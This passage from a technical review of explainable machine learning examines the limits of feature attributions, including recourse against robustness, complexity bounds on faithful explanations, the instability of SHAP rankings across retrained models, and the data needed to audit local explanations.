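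Direct querying also has requirements that feature scores seem to avoid. Someone has to decide how large δ and ε should be, and the guarantee depends on a value of L that may be unknown for a black box. The applicant usually can't query the bank's model, so the bank would have to run the queries and report the answer. Direct querying therefore suits developers and auditors better than the people affected by a decision.

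### Advice that works and advice that doesn't jump

Feature scores designed specifically for recourse, without requiring completeness or linearity, face a different conflict, between providing recourse and being robust. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*.

Feature scores can be read as a direction in which to move, with one entry per feature. A person can change their features by a distance of at most δ, and wants to reach an input that is good enough, for example one that the model accepts. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point towards such an input whenever there is one within that distance. The length of the score vector doesn't matter, and if several directions are suitable, any of them will do. A method is robust if the scores change continuously with the input, so that nearly identical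 people get nearly identical advice.

The theorem applies to every nontrivial measure of the person's benefit that depends only on the model's output before and after the change. For each such measure, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

Van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a new Dutch transport card inspired the paper's main example. A website accepts a profile photo only if there is enough contrast between the person and the background. The model computes the squared difference between their average brightness. Let d be the background's brightness minus the person's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the website requires a difference of at least 0.3 in either direction, and that the user can change the background by at most 0.4. For rejected photos, the following advice works:

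| Brightness difference d | Advice that works |
|---|---|
| Above −0.3 and below −0.1 | Darken the background |
| From −0.1 to 0.1 | Darken or lighten the background |
| Above 0.1 and below 0.3 | Lighten the background |

The score for background brightness must be negative at d = −0.2 and positive at d = 0.2. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. The user whose photo is at that point could get it accepted by either darkening or lightening the background, but a score of zero indicates neither change. The score can avoid zero only by jumping from "darken" to "lighten" at some point, and then two users with almost identical photos get opposite advice.

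The conflict depends on how much users can change. If every user could change the background by 0.6, "lighten the background" would work for all the rejected photos and no jump would be necessary.

In practice, Fokkema and colleagues found that the gradient methods gave every pixel of one rejected photo a score of 0. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score when the person and background were marked by hand. None of these explanations would have helped, because making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged.

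Scores can also point the wrong way. The function f(x) = e^(−x²) has a single peak at 0, and Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives a score of f(x) − 1, which is negative on both sides of the peak. Suppose a person at x = 2 wants a lower output and can move by at most 1. The negative score points left, towards the peak, where the output is higher.

Counterfactual explanations fail on the other property. The nearest acceptable input always provides recourse if it is within reach, so the explanation must sometimes change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. For example, suppose a model rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it. The shortest way out is directly away from the centre, so two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are.

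Fokkema and colleagues would prioritise recourse, since that is the explanation's purpose. This seems right for someone who needs a photo accepted, because either piece of advice works. The jump in advice matters more when two similar applicants compare letters from a bank, or when an applicant's details change slightly while they are following the advice. Only the exact centre of the circle has no unique nearest way out, and such points generally have zero probability. But anyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, so many people could be affected.

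A model avoids the conflict if its accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. There is then always exactly one nearest accepted input, and it moves continuously with x. Linear models have this property, but Fokkema and colleagues warn that adding a single squared feature can destroy it. They expect problematic cases for most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. That expectation is a judgement about practice, since the theorem guarantees only that some problematic model exists, but the photo example shows that such a model can be ordinary.

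A more practical way to avoid the problem is to return a set of attributions instead of one. A user with d = 0.09 would learn that both darkening and lightening the background work, and a user with d = 0.11 would learn that lightening works. Both sets include lightening, so the two users do not receive contradictory advice. The theorem does not rule this out because it applies to methods that return a single vector. However, the explanation is longer, and with many features the set of directions that work could be hard to describe.

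Fokkema and colleagues also suggest explaining the model in terms of more abstract features. For the photo, everyone could get the same advice to increase the contrast, so the advice would never change abruptly. This works as long as users know how to increase the contrast themselves.

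## How long must a fully faithful explanation be?

Many of the failures so far come from restricting the explanation to a fixed form, such as one number per feature. An explainer could avoid them by returning any text or program that reproduces the model's output on every input. The model's own code and weights already do this, but they are too long for anyone to understand, so the explanation would have to be much shorter.

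Kolmogorov complexity measures how short such a description can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can start with a translator for another. No algorithm can compute K(g) for every g, but it is still possible to prove facts about K(g) using counting arguments.

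### The counting argument

A yes-or-no function of ten binary inputs assigns an output to each of 2^10 = 1,024 input combinations, so there are 2^1024 such functions. There are 2^201 − 1 binary strings of at most 200 bits, and each can fully describe at most one function. Explanations of this length can therefore fully describe fewer than one in 2^823 of the functions.

Some of those functions are useful, such as "yes if at least six inputs are 1". Most of the others are tables with no pattern, and even a rough explanation of these has to be long. Suppose we fix an explanation and then choose each of the 1,024 outputs by tossing a coin. The probability that the explanation is right on at least three quarters of the inputs is at most e^(−128), or about 2^(−184). There are fewer than 2^151 explanations of at most 150 bits, so the probability that any of them does this well is below 2^(−33),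 or one in eight billion.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the same argument to explanations almost as long as the full table of outputs, but this claim is too strong. An explanation could list 600 of the 1,024 outputs and, for the other 424, give whichever answer is more common among them. It would need about 600 bits plus a short fixed program, and would be wrong on at most 212 inputs, or 21%. The calculation works only for explanations of up to about 0.18 bits per table entry.

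### Error and permitted complexity

For a model f and a complexity limit k, Rao defines the explanation error ε_f(k) as the smallest error of any function g with K(g) ≤ k. The error can be the average or the largest distance between the outputs of f and g. Raising k never increases ε_f(k), which is zero once k reaches K(f).

The paper's complexity gap theorem shows that any explanation g that is simpler than the model f by more than a fixed constant must differ from it on at least one input. If g matched f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g. The theorem holds for every model, but it guarantees an error on only one input, possibly among billions.

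Rao also claims that the average error must be above zero whenever k is below K(f). This fails if some inputs never occur. Suppose a model refuses every real applicant but follows a long random table for applicants over 200 years old. The explanation "It refuses everyone" then has zero average error, although a complete description of the model would have to include the table.

### Many features and small neighbourhoods

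A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance. To explain such a function of d features, each between 0 and 1, Rao divides the inputs into a grid of small cubes and lists one output per cube. With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two features and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

Rao concludes that explanations grow exponentially with the number of features, but the grid shows only that this length is enough. The function f(x) = x₁ is also Lipschitz, and it needs only a short description however many other features there are. The paper's separate lower bound grows only roughly in proportion to d, and it is false for constant functions, which a very short program explains perfectly.

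The counting argument can repair the claim. Dividing each feature's range into four equal parts gives 4^d cubes. Suppose a function has either a peak of height 0.125 or a dip of the same depth at the centre of each cube. Such functions can all have L = 1. An explanation with an error of at most 0.1 everywhere reveals which cubes have peaks, so the same explanation can't be this accurate for two different patterns. There are 2^(4^d) patterns, so at least one of them needs an explanation of 4^d bits or more. This lower bound is 16 bits for two features and 1,048,576 for ten.

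The exponential growth therefore applies to the hardest Lipschitz functions, though a particular trained model may be much easier to explain. The data can also make the explanation shorter. As Rao points out, inputs with 1,000 features may lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, and then the grid only has to cover that surface.

According to another of the paper's theorems, explaining a function with Lipschitz constant L within a distance r of an input, to within an error δ, takes only about log(Lr/δ) bits. The proof is sound if r is at most δ/L, but the output cannot change by more than δ within that distance. With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and a prediction of 0.6, the explanation is "about 0.6 for everything within 0.1", which a recipient who knows L could work out from the prediction alone.

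For larger neighbourhoods, the proof relies on a program that returns the right value for each small region, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store those values. A neighbourhood containing many of the peaks and dips would need roughly one bit for each peak or dip. A local explanation never has to be longer than a global one with the same worst-case error, but it is much shorter only if the neighbourhood is small or the model is simple there. Even then, it may not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

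### Does this make explanation laws impossible to satisfy?

Rao argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible explanation error at once. Rao assumes that the error must be large when a model is much more complex than its explanation.

The theorem behind this step proves only that the largest error is at least the smallest possible distance between a correct output and a different one. For outputs that can take any value between 0 and 1, that distance is zero. For yes-or-no outputs it is 1, whether the explanation is wrong on one input or all of them. The bound doesn't grow with the model's complexity in either case.

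A short explanation can have a small error even when a fully faithful one must be long. Suppose a model follows a short scoring rule, except that a coin toss at each of a million inputs decides whether to add 0.001 to the score. A complete description of the model will almost certainly need about a million bits, but the original rule is never wrong by more than 0.001.

For yes-or-no decisions, the claim holds if even one wrong answer counts as more than a negligible error. A broader version holds for most random functions, because no short explanation of them is right even three quarters of the time. But a model that has learned useful patterns from data is not a random function, and the theorem does not show how far such a model could be simplified.

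The law may not ask for a nearly complete account either. European data protection law, as quoted by Babic and Cohen (2024), refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which need not reproduce every output. The definitions do imply that a rule setting both a maximum length and a maximum error may be impossible to satisfy for some models. Rao sensibly recommends setting the two limits together, for a stated purpose and the inputs relevant to it.

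### Performance, length and complete faithfulness

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) add the model's performance to the trade-off. They prove that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision.

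Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system gives output y for input x. Measured in bits, their inequality is

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X) + 2·log₂(ℓ(X) + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c,

where E is the average over real pairs of inputs X and correct outputs Y.

- −log₂ Q(Y|X) is the log perplexity, which measures performance. It is 0 if the system is certain of the correct output, and it rises as the system gives that output less probability.
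- ℓ(X) is the length of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to input X.
- C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X. Its average measures the complexity of the environment.
- c is a constant, possibly negative, that does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation to compress outputs. Anyone who knows the system's probabilities can give each output a code of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. Together with a fixed decoder, the explanation and the code form a program that computes y from x, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

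For example, suppose the only correct answer is a particular million-bit string that no shorter program can produce. A system that always gives this answer has a log perplexity of zero, so its explanation must be about a million bits long. If the correct answer is instead a new sequence of a million coin tosses each time, C(Y|X) is still about a million. But no system can then have an average log perplexity below a million, and "every bit is a fair coin toss" completely explains the best system. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the true relation between inputs and outputs has no short description.

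The result also sets no useful minimum length for explaining a loan decision, because a very short program can print "yes" or "no", so C(Y|X) is never more than a small constant. The result matters for systems with long outputs, such as text or images.

Suzuki and Wang reject a more obvious measure of the environment's complexity, the length of the shortest program for the true distribution P of outputs given inputs, because a tiny change to P can make this program arbitrarily long. They start with a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability to an output that takes a very long program to describe. Any exact description of the new distribution must identify that output, but the simple distribution still predicts almost perfectly. The argument about regulation had the same weakness, since in the example with coin tosses worth 0.001, the complexity of an exact description was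 a poor guide to good approximations.

The argument that length matters rests on how much a person can read. At 238 words per minute, a person reading without a break would get through about 4 billion bits of English in a year. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each would take about four years to read. A long explanation with a regular pattern can be replaced by a short program that generates it, so if no short explanation exists, no long but regular one does either.

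Suzuki and Wang do not prove that real language tasks are complex in their sense, and C(Y|X) cannot be computed in general. They point out that text generation worked poorly until large models arrived. This is reasonable evidence, but it shows only that people had not found a small program that generates text well.

A system's code and weights count as a completely faithful explanation, so the inequality applies to models as well as explanations. If the environment is complex enough, any system that performs well in it must be large. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They leave open how much shorter an explanation could be if it were slightly unfaithful.

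### When does a short approximation exist?

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how to approximate a classifier with decision trees. They build each tree from a fixed set of simple yes-or-no questions and measure its complexity by its depth, the largest number of questions needed to classify any input. The error is the share of inputs, under a given data distribution, on which the tree disagrees with the classifier.

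They prove that exactly one of three cases holds, provided the set of questions has a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexibly the questions can separate points). We can illustrate the cases with a classifier that answers "yes" inside a disc of radius 1:

| Questions and data | What trees can achieve |
|---|---|
| The tree may use only vertical lines | For some data, no tree gets close to the classifier |
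| The tree may use any straight lines | Trees can get as close as desired, but no depth limit based on accuracy alone works for all data |
| The tree may use any straight lines, and no data lie in a narrow ring around the disc | One fixed depth is enough for all data and every level of accuracy |

In the last case, the tree's lines can form a polygon within the empty ring. Eight sides are enough if the ring is 0.1 wide, and 23 if it is 0.01 wide. Without the ring, data points can lie ever closer to the edge of the disc, and the tree needs more and more lines to separate those inside from those outside.

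Surprisingly, no case lies between the last two, such as one where the required depth grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. Suppose that for every data distribution, some tree of depth d does better than a coin toss by a fixed margin. Bressan and colleagues show that a majority vote among a fixed number of such trees can then reach any desired accuracy. They turn the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of each tree to every leaf of the one before.

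A tree of fixed depth can still be far too large to read. Joining 15 trees of depth 4 in this way produces a tree of depth 60. The theorem also allows a different tree for each distribution and level of accuracy. Because the error is an average, the tree can be wrong about rare inputs. Bressan and colleagues prove that the trees exist but do not address how hard they are to find.

The disc also shows how much the length of an explanation depends on its vocabulary. The formula x² + y² ≤ 1 is short, yet no fixed number of straight lines reproduces the disc for all data. If the tree could test whether a point is within a distance of 1 from the centre, one test would be enough. In Kolmogorov complexity, a new vocabulary adds at most a fixed number of bits, but a person may have to learn the concept before they can use the explanation.

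### One explanation or many

An explainer can also keep each explanation simple by giving a different one for each situation. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) studies the drawback of this for methods that switch features off, such as LIME and SHAP. In the paper's example, an AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and gives three positive test results the weights 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without the third result and expects 2 units, because the remaining weights add up to 2. The system instead recommends 3 units and now weights the remaining results 1.5 each.

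An explanation is called efficient if it matches the model's output at the input being explained, and a method is called consistent if it uses the same explanatory function for every input. If the model is not a simple function, a consistent method that returns simple functions cannot give an efficient explanation for every input, because a single function that matched the model at every input would be the model. The proof is almost the same as that of the complexity gap theorem, and it also doesn't show how large the mismatch must be.

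The toy function x₁·x₂ illustrates the choice. If switching off a feature means setting it to 0, each feature has a SHAP score of 0.5 at (1, 1). Adding the scores of the features that are on gives the right output when both or neither are on, but gives 0.5 instead of 0 when only one is on. The linear function with the smallest average squared error is 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases.

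Zhang and colleagues call this second kind of explanation truthful. They write the model as a sum of terms, each involving one feature or a product of several, and require the explanation to reproduce a chosen set of readable terms exactly. For the toy function, adding the product of the two features to the readable terms removes the error.

They also put a number on the trade-off. Suppose an explainer divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own explanation. Then

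total error + total disagreement ≥ error of the best single explanation,

where disagreement is the distance of each group's explanation from their average. An explainer can therefore reduce the error below that of the best single explanation only by letting its explanations differ from one another.

In experiments, they queried models with random features switched off and fitted the readable terms to the models' outputs. On ImageNet photographs divided into 16 regions, a version with nine separate explanations had 31.8 times less error than Integrated Gradients when at most one region was hidden. The comparison favours the new method because it minimises this kind of error and Integrated Gradients does not. The new method's explanations can also be much longer, since 16 regions allow up to 697 terms involving three regions or fewer, compared with 16 scores for Integrated Gradients.

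### Short answers to particular questions

Despite these results, a short explanation can be entirely correct about part of a model. For a function of ten binary inputs, the rule "whenever the first two inputs are 1, the answer is yes" fixes 256 of the 1,024 outputs. The rule is far from complete, since 2^768 functions fit it, but it is enough for someone whose first two inputs are 1 to know the answer. Such a rule can be true only if the model has some regularity. If coin tosses had chosen the outputs, this rule would hold with a probability of only 2^(−256).

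Some questions about a model have short answers no matter how complex the model is. For example, one bit is enough to answer whether changing an applicant's race ever changes the decision, though finding that answer may take a very large number of queries or access to the model's internals.

People cannot always understand an explanation, even when it is short and complete. Consider a model that approves an application if the first bit of the application's SHA-256 hash is 1. SHA-256 is a standard procedure for scrambling data, and its full specification takes only a few pages. An applicant could read every step and still have no practical way to predict the decision without running the calculation.

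## Why do explanations change when a model is retrained?

Many different models, together called a Rashomon set, can fit the same data about equally well. Training produces one of them, and which one depends on incidental factors such as the random seed or the choice of training rows. SHAP scores describe that particular model, so retraining can change them even when accuracy stays the same.

Correlated features make the set of models that fit the data equally well larger, because one feature can stand in for another. Suppose two features have an average of 0 and are always equal, like one measurement recorded twice. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make the same prediction for every real case. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the version of SHAP that varies features independently correctly gives these models different scores of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), respectively.

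A strong but imperfect correlation between two features leaves almost as much freedom in how a model weights them. Suppose the true relation is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and each feature has a variance of 1. A model with weights 1 + δ and 1 − δ adds 2δ²(1 − ρ) to the mean squared error, where ρ is the correlation. For δ = 0.1, this is 0.02 if the features are independent but only 0.002 at ρ = 0.9. When the added error is this small, minor differences between training samples can determine which feature gets more weight.

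Scores can differ between good models even without correlation. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features and trained five kinds of model, all with low error. The average sizes of the SHAP scores were:

| Model | Credit history | Inquiries | Late payments | Credit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
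| True formula | 31.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Random forest | 29.6 | 35.8 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Support vector machine | 27.7 | 35.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Basic neural network | 30.5 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Convolutional network | 35.4 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Recurrent network | 31.4 | 41.8 | 22.1 | 23.7 |

The two most important features are the same in all five models. The order of the other two features, which are nearly equal in the true formula, is reversed in two of the models.

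### Why no ranking can have everything

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads study rankings of features by their importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP scores. They consider three properties:

- Faithful: if one feature is more important than another in the model, it ranks higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
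- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This is unrelated to additive completeness.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the more important of two features differs between models, as it does between 2x₁ and 2x₂. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say x₁ above x₂. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for the model 2x₂, where x₂ is more important, so it isn't faithful to that model. Placing x₂ above x₁ causes the same problem with 2x₁.

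This is close to a truism, since one order can't match two models that order the features differently. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step. The proof assumes only that the two features change places between models, and it is harder to say when that happens.

The paper's main answer is a symmetry argument. It applies when swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of features and outcomes unchanged. In any model where one of these features is more important, swapping the two inputs produces a new model that is exactly as accurate, but with the importance of the two features exchanged.

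The argument applies only when features are interchangeable. Correlation alone isn't enough, although the paper's abstract suggests that it is. In data on 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their importance ranking was stable because age was about three times as important. Correlation still matters because it makes models that rely mainly on one feature almost as accurate as models that rely equally on both, so training is more likely to produce them.

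The version of SHAP that accounts for correlation reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with ρ = 0.9, their scores at x₁ = x₂ = 1 are 1.1 and 0.9 for the model 2x₁, and 0.9 and 1.1 for 2x₂. The scores differ by 0.2 instead of 2, but which feature ranks higher still depends on the model.

### How unequal the scores can become

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much a model favours one of two similar features. Their main case is gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses x₁, it removes much of the signal that x₁ shares with x₂. The part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict has a variance of only 1 − ρ².

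The paper assumes that the trees divide their splits in proportion to the signal available. With T trees, x₁ gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and x₂ gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). It also assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. The ratio of the two importances is then

1/(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.9, 100 trees would use x₁ about 84 times and x₂ about 16 times, a ratio of about 5.3. In experiments with XGBoost, a boosting program, the ratio of splits at this correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

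For trees with a single split, the paper can explain most of the difference. One split captures only 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing ρ² with 0.64ρ² to account for this lowers the predicted ratio to 2.1, close to the measured 2.0. For trees ten levels deep, however, the ratio was already 2.2 at ρ = 0.3, so correlation does not explain most of the imbalance.

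Lean also verified that this formula follows from the assumptions about splits and importance, but it can't show that XGBoost satisfies those assumptions. The impossibility proof doesn't use them, so it is unaffected if they fail.

A random forest trains its trees independently, so the ratio should approach 1 as trees are added, but even a tiny remaining difference can determine the order.

### How often the order changes

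Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a standard dataset of breast tumours and compared how the models' explanations ranked two measures of tumour size that had a correlation of 0.98. The order of the two changed at a rate of 48%, where 50% would be chance. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% had a rate above 10%. Some of these changes arose because each model had its own training and test patients. When only the random seed varied, the share of pairs above 10% fell to 23%.

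Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of pairs above the threshold. Most of this instability came from retraining rather than from the random sampling that SHAP uses for these networks. When the researchers recomputed the scores of a single network 20 times, only 11% of pairs were unstable.

One simulation of 10,000 loan applications used 25 models trained on data that included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants, at least one of the models would have given a different main reason for the rejection.

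Their survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models for each. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, so the 68% doesn't show how much of a typical ranking changes. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative estimate because, with 20 models, a pair with a true rate of 10% crosses the threshold only 32% of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% also crosses it 7.5% of the time. With 20 such pairs, at least one would cross it 79% of the time if they were independent. The survey could therefore also overstate the problem, especially for datasets with many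 features.

### When a changed explanation is a wrong one

When a rejected applicant asks why the bank's model refused the loan, the answer should describe the model that made the decision. That explanation isn't wrong just because a retrained model would have a different one. But the difference may show that the bank's choice of model was arbitrary, and the applicant could fairly complain about that.

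A medical researcher who asks which tumour measurement matters most is using the model only to learn about tumours. If retraining reverses the measurements' order of importance half the time, reporting the order from one model as a finding about tumours is a serious error.

Caraker and colleagues recognise this distinction but blur it in some of their practical claims. They describe SHAP audits for hidden discrimination as a coin flip when a stand-in for race or sex is correlated with another feature of similar importance. That is true when two auditors each retrain the model, but auditors who examine the same deployed model should get the same ranking, apart from any sampling error. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible result.

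A stable ranking doesn't show what causes the outcome either. Li distinguishes explanations of a model, of the observed data, of the wider population and of the causal mechanism, and notes that each needs stronger evidence than the one before. A feature can rank as useful for prediction across models even if changing it would not change the outcome.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains about 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. It leaves the deployed model unchanged and reports two features as tied if the difference between their averages is too small to distinguish from chance.

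The number of models needed depends on the size of the true difference. Let Δ be the average difference in importance between two features, and σ its standard deviation across models. Averaging M models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, M must be at least

2.71·σ²/Δ².

If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two measures of tumour size, Δ was about 0.15σ, which requires about 120 models.

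The experiments fit this pattern. Averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed order to below 1% in one simulation, and from 16–19% to 3–4% in another. With 25 models, the two tumour measures still changed order at a rate of 30%. The paper reports a rate of zero for 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so there was probably only one possible average and nothing to compare it with.

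If two features are equally important, no number of models can establish an order. A tie is then correct for the population, and the method gives up completeness to report it. But a tie can also mean there were too few models to detect a small difference. A pair close to the cut-off may be tied in one set of 25 models and ordered in the next.

An averaged explanation may not describe any model in use. For the models 2x₁ and 2x₂, the average scores at x₁ = x₂ = 1 are (1, 1), which suggests that both features matter. But if the bank uses 2x₁, an applicant gains nothing by raising x₂. Similarly, the paper advises telling rejected applicants that income and debt are jointly the main risk factors, which could be false of the model used to reject them.

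The bank could avoid this by using the average of the models' predictions, because SHAP is linear. In the SHAP formula, v(S) is an average output, so its value for a sum of models is the sum of its values for each model. The scores are weighted sums of differences in v, so they also add across models. Averaging the signed scores of 25 models therefore gives the exact scores of the model that averages their outputs. DASH instead averages the scores' absolute values, so its results are not the exact scores of that model.

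SHAP's linearity doesn't conflict with its additive completeness, although Caraker and colleagues misread Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that it must.

### Collecting a set of explanations

Another response is to collect many explanations instead of many sets of scores. Li's RashomonLLM, published in July 2026, does this with a system of language models. One model writes rules that explain a set of labelled examples, a second uses the rules to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions based on the errors. The system varies the prompts and randomly hides features to produce 50 explanations by default. It then splits them into individual claims and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations.

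On the simulated credit scores, the resulting explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the true importance of the features, compared with 0.71 for SHAP applied to the black-box models. On data about 165,034 bank customers, the system predicted who would leave with 92.1% accuracy. The winning entry in a public competition reached 90.2%, and the language model without explanations reached 90.3%. Using 50 explanations instead of 10 raised accuracy only from 91.8% to 92.1%, and using 200 did not raise it further.

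These results concern patterns in the data. Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true relation between features and outcomes. The system makes its own predictions from the explanations and doesn't show why another deployed model made a decision.

The majority vote also discards much of the information in a set of explanations. Suppose 26 of the 50 explanations include only a tumour's perimeter and 24 include only its area. The final explanation would include only perimeter, and another run could easily produce area instead. Showing both versions with their shares would let the reader see that the data don't settle which feature matters.

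Li argues on theoretical grounds for using a set, because any single simplified explanation is wrong for some inputs, and future data may contain more of those inputs. Li acknowledges that the merged explanation is also a single explanation, but expects it to be wrong for fewer inputs.

### Measuring stability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed an index in February 2026 to measure how much explanations change. They apply a small change, such as adding noise to the input, duplicating a feature or updating the model, and calculate the average distance Δ between the old and new explanations. The index is

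1/(1 + Δ),

so it equals 1 if nothing changes and 0.5 if the average distance is 1.

Their definition of a model update includes retraining with a new seed, but the experiments compared successive versions of a model during one training run. The distances were:

| Method | Brain recordings | Movement sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
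| Random scores | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Random scores changed less than SHAP scores on the brain recordings and the electricity data, so by this measure they were more reliable. The negative value for SHAP must be an error or come from a different calculation, since a distance can't be negative. The researchers constructed their own method, MCIR, in a way that makes its distance zero throughout.

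An explainer that always returns the same scores also gets a perfect index of 1 for stability over time. Sengupta and colleagues used each explainer's top features to predict the outcome. The features from a constant explanation had no predictive value. Those from a simple gradient method explained 87% of the variation in the outcome, although its stability index was only 0.21.

They conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. For questions about a particular model, it isn't necessary either. If a model switches from using x₁ to using x₂ during training, a correct explanation of it has to change, which lowers the index.

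## Can an outsider check whether an explanation is true?

A rejected applicant sees only one decision and one explanation, both from the bank, and a bank with something to hide can shape its explanations to look harmless. Applicants, or a regulator acting for them, could pool the decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data such an audit needs.

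### What the auditor measures

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation of a classifier f at an input x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). Rₓ is a region that contains x, and gₓ is a simple classifier meant to agree with f inside that region. For an anchor, Rₓ is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and gₓ gives all of them the label that f gives x. They treat a gradient as a linear classifier on a small ball around x, and they treat LIME in much the same way.

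The audit uses three quantities:

- The local loss at x is the probability that gₓ and f disagree on a random input from Rₓ. For an anchor, this is 1 minus the precision.
- The explainability loss L_γ is the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses.
- The local mass at x is the probability that a random input falls in Rₓ. The smallest local mass over all inputs is the explainer's locality, λ.

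The threshold γ distinguishes cases with the same average local loss. An average of 5% could mean that every explanation is slightly wrong, or that 10% of people get explanations that are wrong half the time. With γ = 0.2, the explainability loss is 0 in the first case and 10% in the second.

The auditor sees n random inputs, each with the model's label and the explanation, but cannot choose them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this realistic because providers try to disclose as little as possible. The audit succeeds if its estimate lies between L_γ(1+ε₁) − ε₂ and L_γ(1−ε₁) + ε₂. This range allows a small error ε₁ in the threshold and ε₂ in the share.

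### Why small regions make checking expensive

An auditor can check an explanation only against other inputs in the region it covers. Suppose a model has 20 independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the region spans half the range of every feature. A random input falls inside with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Among 10,000 applicants, the chance that any of the others falls in a particular applicant's region is below 1%. The auditor would need about 727,000 applicants for an even chance of finding another one in that region. A region that held 1% of inputs would have to span 79% of the range of every feature.

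An auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, but this doesn't solve the problem. For any auditor, and any data in which at least one feature varies continuously, there are a classifier and an anchor-type explainer for which the audit fails with probability at least 1/3 whenever

n ≤ c₀/(ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The theorem requires γ below 1/3, tolerances below 1/48 and λ below ε₂². The proof constructs two kinds of classifier with different explainability losses. Unless at least on the order of 1/ε observed inputs fall in the same region, the observed labels are equally likely under both kinds, so the auditor can only guess between them.

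Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an audit that works. It splits the inputs into two groups and uses the second to check the explanations given to the first. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

inputs. As the tolerances shrink, both bounds grow in proportion to 1/λ, but they can be far apart for a particular audit. In the 20-feature example, with both tolerances at 0.01, the constants in the proof give a lower bound of only about 13,000 inputs. With γ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the audit that works would need about 6.7 trillion. Even if it only had to distinguish local losses of 5% from 15%, and could be off by 5 percentage points in the share, it would need 2.3 billion.

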